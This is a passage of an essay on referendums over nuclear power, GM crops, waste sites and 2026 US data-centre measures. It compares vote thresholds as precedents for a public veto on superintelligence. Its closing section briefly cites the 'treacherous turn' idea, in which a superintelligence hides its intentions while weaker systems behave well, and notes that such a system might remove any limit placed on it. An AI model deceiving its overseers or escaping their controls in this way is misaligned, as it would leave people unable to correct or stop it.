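On 5 November 1978 the law lost by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, or 50.5 per cent to 49.5, on a turnout of 64 per cent. If 15,035 of the no voters had voted yes, the plant would have started. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and some of his opponents probably voted no for that reason, whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed, and his party won an absolute majority at the next election. A government that wanted to learn what the public thought of superintelligence would have to avoid making the vote a judgement on the government.

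Kreisky's government accepted its narrow defeat, and six weeks later parliament banned nuclear power. Some politicians tried to reverse the ban, but they had little chance after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and in 1999 parliament put the ban into the constitution. Zwentendorf never operated. Austria built a coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr instead, so rejecting nuclear power led to more air pollution and carbon emissions.

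The result also depended on which outcome was the default. If the ballot had asked whether to ban nuclear power, and a ban had needed two-thirds of the vote, the ban would have won 50.5 per cent with the same opinions and failed, and the plant would have started. The ban would also have failed under a 40 per cent approval quorum, because less than 32 per cent of the electorate voted against the plant.

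### Bans and pauses in Italy and Switzerland

Italian citizens can use a referendum to repeal a law but not to write one, so opponents of nuclear power could not ask voters directly whether they wanted reactors. On 8 November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on whether to repeal three provisions. The first let a government committee choose sites for nuclear plants when the regions failed to do so, the second rewarded municipalities that accepted nuclear or coal plants, and the third allowed the state electricity company to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Turnout was 65 per cent, above the quorum of half the electorate. About 81 per cent voted to repeal the first provision, 80 per cent the second and 72 per cent the third.

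None of these repeals closed a reactor, but politicians took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and Italy had shut all its plants by 1990. Their reading was reasonable, but it went beyond the questions on the ballot. A law on superintelligence could prevent doubt about what a vote means by stating beforehand what a yes or a no would change.

In 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's government called the phase-out a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and proposed up to ten new reactors. Opponents collected signatures for a referendum to repeal the law that allowed the reactors. In March 2011, three months before the vote, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The government suspended its programme, hoping to make the referendum unnecessary, and Berlusconi admitted that a vote so soon after the accident could rule out nuclear power for years. A court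 let the vote go ahead. Turnout was about 57 per cent, and 94 per cent of voters chose repeal.

Berlusconi had an obvious interest in avoiding the vote, but he had a point about its timing. A second vote a year or two later would have tested whether the fear lasted. Italy has not held one, but in 2025 Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a draft law to allow new reactors, arguing that modern designs differ from the ones voters had rejected. AI developers could make the same argument about any new kind of system, which is a reason to define a ban's scope by what systems can do rather than how engineers build them.

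Switzerland allows a cleaner comparison between a permanent ban and a temporary one, because it voted on both on the same day. On 23 September 1990, one initiative proposed phasing out nuclear power and another proposed building no new plants for ten years. Each needed a majority of voters and of cantons. The phase-out failed with about 47 per cent of the vote, and the pause passed with 54.5 per cent. Turnout was about 40 per cent. At least one voter in 14 therefore supported the pause but not the phase-out. If those voters had also voted against the pause, it would have failed.

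The same thing happened with genetic engineering, though over a longer period. In 1998 two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms. In November 2005 almost 56 per cent, and a majority in every canton, approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, on a turnout of 42 per cent. The two proposals also differed in scope, so the comparison with 1990 is loose. Still, both cases suggest that voters may approve a temporary ban when they would reject a permanent one.

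Switzerland used its moratorium on genetically modified crops to study them. A national research programme ran field trials and other studies, and concluded in 2012 that the crops posed no particular danger to health or the environment but would bring Swiss farmers only modest economic gains. Parliament then extended the moratorium, as it had before, and it was still in force 20 years after the vote. Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence could call this a proper use of the public's veto, because people are entitled to refuse a safe product that offers them little. Critics of the Statement could say that a pause for research had become a permanent ban without another referendum.

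Switzerland's pause on new nuclear plants ended in 2000, as planned. In 2003 about 58 per cent of voters rejected a renewal. In 2017, after Fukushima, about 58 per cent approved an energy law that bans new plants, and in 2025 the government asked parliament to lift that ban. Swiss policy on new reactors has changed direction several times since 1990, although the country has had no nuclear accident and built no new reactor in that time.

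### Votes to keep or build reactors

Lithuania had promised to close its Ignalina nuclear plant as a condition of joining the European Union, because the reactors resembled those at Chernobyl. On 12 October 2008 Lithuanians voted on whether to keep the plant running for as long as it was technically safe, but no later than the completion of a new one. Of the valid votes, 91.4 per cent were in favour. The referendum failed because it required a turnout of more than half and only 48.4 per cent voted, even though a parliamentary election was held the same day. About 42,000 more voters would have made the result valid, even if all of them had voted no.

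Ignalina closed at the end of 2009, which left Lithuania dependent on energy from Russia. A valid yes vote might not have kept the plant open, because Lithuania had promised to close it in a treaty with the other EU members.

Four years later, on 14 October 2012, Lithuanians voted on whether to build a new nuclear plant. Turnout was 52.6 per cent, and 64.8 per cent voted no. The vote was only advisory, but the project never went ahead. In 2008 voters had supported the old Ignalina plant, which the European Commission considered too dangerous, and now they rejected a modern one. The Fukushima accident explains part of the change, and people may also have been thinking about electricity bills, jobs at the existing plant and the price of a new one. If so, the yes votes of 2008 are poor evidence that Ignalina was safe.

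On 27 January 2013 Bulgaria voted on whether to develop nuclear energy by building a new plant. This was widely understood to mean Belene, an unfinished plant on the Danube that the government had stopped building in 2010. The yes side won 61.5 per cent of the valid votes and a majority in all 31 electoral divisions. But the result would be binding only if turnout was at least as high as in the last parliamentary election, about 60 per cent, and it was 20.2 per cent.

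Bulgarian law also had a lower threshold, which obliged parliament to consider the question if turnout was above 20 per cent. Turnout passed this by fewer than 15,000 people, but the referendum did not decide what happened to the plant. Parliament decided a month later to abandon Belene, revived the project in 2018, and in 2023 supported selling the reactors to Ukraine.

Taiwan has voted on nuclear power three times in seven years, each time under a rule that yes votes must outnumber no votes and come from at least a quarter of the electorate. In November 2018, on the day of local elections, 59.5 per cent voted to delete a legal deadline of 2025 for closing all reactors. Turnout was about 55 per cent, so the yes votes came from about 30 per cent of the electorate and the proposal passed. Legislators deleted the deadline, but the government continued the phase-out that the proposal's supporters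 had wanted to end. It let the operating licences expire, and the last reactor stopped in May 2025.

In December 2021 Taiwan's voters rejected resuming construction of an unfinished fourth nuclear plant, by 52.8 per cent to 47.2. On 23 August 2025 they voted on restarting a reactor at the Maanshan plant, which had closed three months earlier. The question was whether the plant should continue operating "provided that the competent authority confirms there are no safety concerns". Voters cast 4,341,432 votes for and 1,511,693 against, or 74.2 per cent in favour. But turnout was 29.5 per cent, and the proposal fell about 659,000 short of the 5,000,523 yes votes it needed.

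Between the 2018 and 2025 votes, the yes side's share rose by almost 15 points, but its number of votes fell by about 1.5 million. The questions differed, so the two results do not measure a change of opinion. One likely reason for the fall is that the 2025 referendum did not coincide with a general or local election. If the same law applied to a referendum on lifting a superintelligence ban, the government could make approval more or less likely by choosing the date.

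Maanshan is also the closest precedent for the Statement's two conditions, since voters had to decide whether they wanted the reactor if experts found it safe. They voted before the experts had finished. A yes vote on such a question leaves the final decision to the safety authority, so people who distrust the authority can protect themselves only by voting no. After the proposal failed, Taiwan's state electricity company still went on to study whether the plant could restart, which the law did not prohibit.

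Kazakhstan voted on building its first nuclear plant since Soviet times on 6 October 2024. Officially, 71.1 per cent were in favour on a turnout of 63.7 per cent, and in 2025 the government chose the Russian company Rosatom to lead the work. But Kazakhstan is an authoritarian state, and before the vote the police detained activists who opposed the plant. The result would have met a two-thirds threshold and a 40 per cent approval quorum, but neither rule can establish consent if opponents cannot campaign.

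### The same votes under other rules

The table applies four rules to 12 of these votes. A yes vote restricted the technology in the first four rows and allowed it in the other eight. Each quorum rule also requires more yes votes than no votes. The figures are rounded for the three Swiss and Italian votes that passed narrowly or on several questions at once. The row for Italy in 1987 uses the question on choosing sites.

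| Vote | Yes share | Turnout | Yes votes as share of electorate | Actual result | Simple majority | Two-thirds | 50% turnout quorum | 40% approval quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy 1987, nuclear sites | 81% | 65% | About 46% | Passed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Switzerland 1990, pause on new reactors | 54.5% | 40% | About 22% | Passed | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Switzerland 2005, pause on modified crops | 56% | 42% | About 23% | Passed | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
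| Italy 2011, repeal of nuclear law | 94% | 57% | Over 50% | Passed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Austria 1978, start Zwentendorf | 49.5% | 64% | 31% | Failed | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Lithuania 2008, keep Ignalina | 91.4% | 48% | 43% | Failed | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Lithuania 2012, new plant | 35.2% | 53% | 18% | Failed | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Bulgaria 2013, new plant | 61.5% | 20% | 12% | Not binding | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
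| Taiwan 2018, end the 2025 deadline | 59.5% | 55% | About 30% | Passed | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Taiwan 2021, fourth plant | 47.2% | 41% | About 19% | Failed | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Kazakhstan 2024, new plant | 71.1% | 64% | About 45% | Passed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Taiwan 2025, restart Maanshan | 74.2% | 30% | 22% | Failed | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Half of the results depend on the approval rule. Under a simple majority rule, the Belene proposal would have passed, as would the proposals to restart Maanshan and, as far as Lithuanian voters could decide it, to keep Ignalina open. A two-thirds rule would have changed five results. The Ignalina and Maanshan proposals would have passed, but both Swiss pauses and the Taiwanese proposal of 2018 would have failed.

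The Swiss pauses show that a high threshold is not always the cautious choice. Neither pause won close to two-thirds of the national vote, so both would have failed under a two-thirds rule. Swiss companies could then have applied to build reactors in the 1990s, and farmers could have planted genetically modified crops. Turnout was also too low in both votes to meet either quorum in the table, as it is in many Swiss referendums.

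Lithuania's 2008 vote is the only one in the table that failed a turnout quorum but would have passed an approval quorum. More than four in ten of all eligible voters supported the Ignalina nuclear plant, a larger share than backed any other proposal to allow a technology in a free vote. As in Italy, opponents helped defeat the proposal by staying at home, which kept turnout below the quorum.

No free vote in the table on building or starting a new reactor reached either two-thirds in favour or 40 per cent of the electorate. The two free votes that passed two-thirds in favour of nuclear power concerned plants that had run for decades. These results are only weak evidence that a superintelligence proposal, which would be newer than any reactor, could not reach a high threshold, because the table mostly includes countries where nuclear power was already controversial. Countries that wanted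 reactors usually built them without a referendum. France has dozens and has never held a national referendum on them.

### Local consent to waste and mosquitoes

Some decisions put most of the risk on one place. Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, funded by the companies that produce the waste, has to bury used nuclear fuel deep underground and promised to do so only where the local community was willing. In October 2024 the municipality of South Bruce, Ontario, asked its voters whether to declare it a willing host. They voted in favour by 1,604 to 1,526, or 51.2 per cent to 48.8, on a turnout of about 69 per cent. The result was binding because Ontario law requires at least half of the electors to vote, and they did.

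South Bruce agreed by a margin of 78 votes to host a site that would have to contain the waste for hundreds of thousands of years. Under a two-thirds rule, or a 40 per cent approval quorum, it would have refused. The organisation chose another site a month later, near the town of Ignace in north-western Ontario, where about 77 per cent had said yes in a local poll. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, the Indigenous community there, had also agreed to detailed studies of the site. The choice may have depended more on geology, cost or Indigenous consent than on the 78 votes. But a developer that can choose between several places has a reason to go where support is strongest, even if the law requires only a simple majority. No comparable choice exists for superintelligence, because its worst risks would be the same wherever a company built it.

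In 2016, voters in a Florida suburb opposed a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes, while voters in the county as a whole supported one. The British company Oxitec wanted to release the mosquitoes in Key Haven, a suburb of Key West, to reduce a species that spreads dengue and Zika. The US Food and Drug Administration had concluded in August that the trial would have no significant effect on the environment. On 8 November, about 65 per cent of voters in Key Haven opposed it, while about 58 per cent in Monroe County, which includes Key Haven, supported a trial in the county.

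The votes were advisory, and the decision belonged to the elected local mosquito control board, which approved a trial somewhere other than Key Haven. In 2021 Oxitec began releasing a newer strain on other islands in the same county, without a second referendum. Key Haven had in effect won a veto over releases there, and people on the other islands had consented only as part of a county-wide majority. This was a fair compromise for a local trial. The case also shows that the size of the unit can decide a vote, since Key Haven would have lost if officials had considered only the county-wide result.

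### American data centres in 2026

The largest group of local votes on a technology connected with AI took place in the United States in 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI systems. They favoured limits in 40, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, written for developers and investors, gives the same count. Voters had also favoured limits in six measures earlier in the year, bringing the total to 46 out of 47 (McCauley's count below includes them all).

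Voters went against data centres on 40 of the 41 measures. They approved 27 that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Only five of the 27 were complete bans. Twelve were partial bans, some of them only on large centres, and three were six-month pauses in Maine. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, so the 40-to-one count exaggerates how much the law changed. The National Law Review adds that state law in many cases protects projects that already have approval.

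Two of the measures come close to a ban that only a public vote can lift. According to Bonatesta, Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development above 50 acres, and for smaller ones that would need over 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water daily. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires voters' approval for a project costing more than $450 million on a proposed data centre site. Voters there will decide on one specific project at a time, which gives them more control than a single vote on all data centres would.

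Both rules depend on a number, as do the many Ohio and Midwestern limits set at 25 megawatts. The National Law Review reports in general terms that critics doubt these figures have a clear technical basis and point out that they are hard to measure. A developer could also plan a project just below the limit, and the computing limits in the proposed bans on superintelligence have the same weakness.

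The majorities were often large. In Boulder City, Nevada, nearly 71 per cent voted against allowing data centres on city land (Heath, 2026, *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*). Registered Republicans outnumber Democrats there by more than two to one, and the same voters re-elected a mayor who had been open to a data centre. In Conneaut, Ohio, about two-thirds backed a local moratorium. Even if the law had required a two-thirds vote for a ban, opponents in such places could have met that threshold or come close.

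The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. About three-quarters of its voters rejected a requirement for extra review of large developments, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had opposed the requirement, and a councillor warned that the developer might withdraw its land from the town and that the town would then lose the tax revenue. Construction had begun less than a month after residents first heard of the project, in September 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the review, also blamed the official ballot wording and said even he would have voted no.

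Another town has since voted in favour of a data centre project that was also already under construction. On 1 December 2026 voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for it, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that the vote was about financing and not directly about whether to build. Two towns are too few to prove that early construction wins votes, and Austrians refused a reactor that was already finished. But voters in Harwood were weighing lost tax revenue from a project they no longer expected to stop, and a superintelligence developer could create the same situation by building as much as the law allowed before a vote.

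These results are weak evidence about superintelligence. The campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Also, a town that refuses a data centre can still use AI that runs elsewhere. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to hold similar votes later in December 2026, both requiring a simple majority.

### Whether narrow results lasted

Qvortrup and Trueblood argue that wide agreement helps the losers accept a result, which implies that narrow results should be less durable than wide ones. The votes on nuclear power and modified crops give this little support. The winning side had less than 56 per cent in four of the 12 votes in the table.

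| Narrow result | Winning share | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978, against starting Zwentendorf | 50.5% | Parliament banned nuclear power and later put the ban in the constitution |
| Taiwan 2021, against a fourth plant | 52.8% | The plant remains unfinished |
| Switzerland 1990, for a ten-year pause | 54.5% | The pause ran its full term, and voters declined to renew it |
| Switzerland 2005, for a pause on crops | 56% | Parliament extended it repeatedly |

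Large majorities also failed to guarantee the outcome voters chose. In Italy, some 80 per cent of voters rejected parts of the nuclear programme, but about two decades later legislators passed a law allowing new reactors, and it took another referendum to stop the plan. The Taiwanese majority of 2018 was larger than any in this table, but the government worked around it within the law. In Lithuania, 91 per cent voted to keep a reactor open, but it closed.

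Sweden's vote of March 1980 is harder to classify because all three plans on the ballot would eventually have ended nuclear power. The two leading plans won 39.1 and 38.7 per cent. Parliament then set 2010 as the final year for reactors. In June 2010 it voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, abandoning a policy that the advisory referendum had shaped for 30 years. Supporters of nuclear power could reasonably say that the public had never rejected it, since voters had no option to keep it.

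The aftermath of a vote seems to have depended more on later accidents and on what the parties agreed than on the margin. Austria's vote came less than five months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. If it had come afterwards, the no side would probably have won by far more, and the same ban would have followed. Chernobyl later made the ban popular with people who had voted yes. Later evidence can make a narrow result widely accepted, and even a landslide can lose influence when the reasons for it fade.

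So few cases cannot settle whether wide results last longer than narrow ones. Suppose later governments reversed four of five narrow results and only one of five wide ones. If the margin made no difference and the five reversals fell at random among the ten results, a contrast at least that large in the same direction would still occur about one time in ten. The real cases are weaker evidence than this because they are not independent. Chernobyl influenced the votes of 1987 and 1990, and Fukushima those of 2011 and 2012. Most of the narrow results also left a ban in place, and a ban stays until somebody gathers the support to remove it. A narrow vote to approve a reactor might have lasted less well, but the table includes none.

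### How superintelligence differs

Voters who approved a reactor could later change their minds, because a reactor can be shut down. Italy closed its plants, Lithuania closed Ignalina, and Austria could have switched off Zwentendorf if it had started. Switching a reactor off does not remove its waste, and parts of the land around Chernobyl are still unsafe to live on, but the power stations stayed under human control. Oxitec's mosquitoes are harder to recall, so the company gave them a gene that kills their female offspring, which is meant to make them die out. Nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system a comparable limit that it could not remove.

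The harm was also limited. An expert group of UN agencies estimated in 2005 that radiation from Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. Other estimates are much higher, but all are far below the number of deaths that critics of superintelligence fear. People survived the accidents and could learn from them. Italians, for example, voted after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, and could choose a safer policy each time. Voters might not get another vote after the first serious accident with a superintelligent system.

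Voters on nuclear power also had more evidence. By the time Kazakhstan voted, more than 400 reactors were running in about 30 countries, with decades of records on accidents and costs. The first vote on superintelligence would have no such record unless another country had already built it. Scientists could test weaker systems, but Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn suggests that their good behaviour might not carry over to a superintelligence.

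Austria lost fairly little by refusing nuclear power. It could burn coal and import electricity, and no neighbour gained a military advantage from the idle plant at Zwentendorf. A country that refused superintelligence alone might lose far more if a rival went ahead. The Austrian case also shows how little a country protects itself by refusing a technology that others use. When Chernobyl exploded in 1986, eight years after Austria's voters rejected nuclear power, wind and rain carried the fallout to Austria, which became one of the most contaminated countries outside the Soviet Union.
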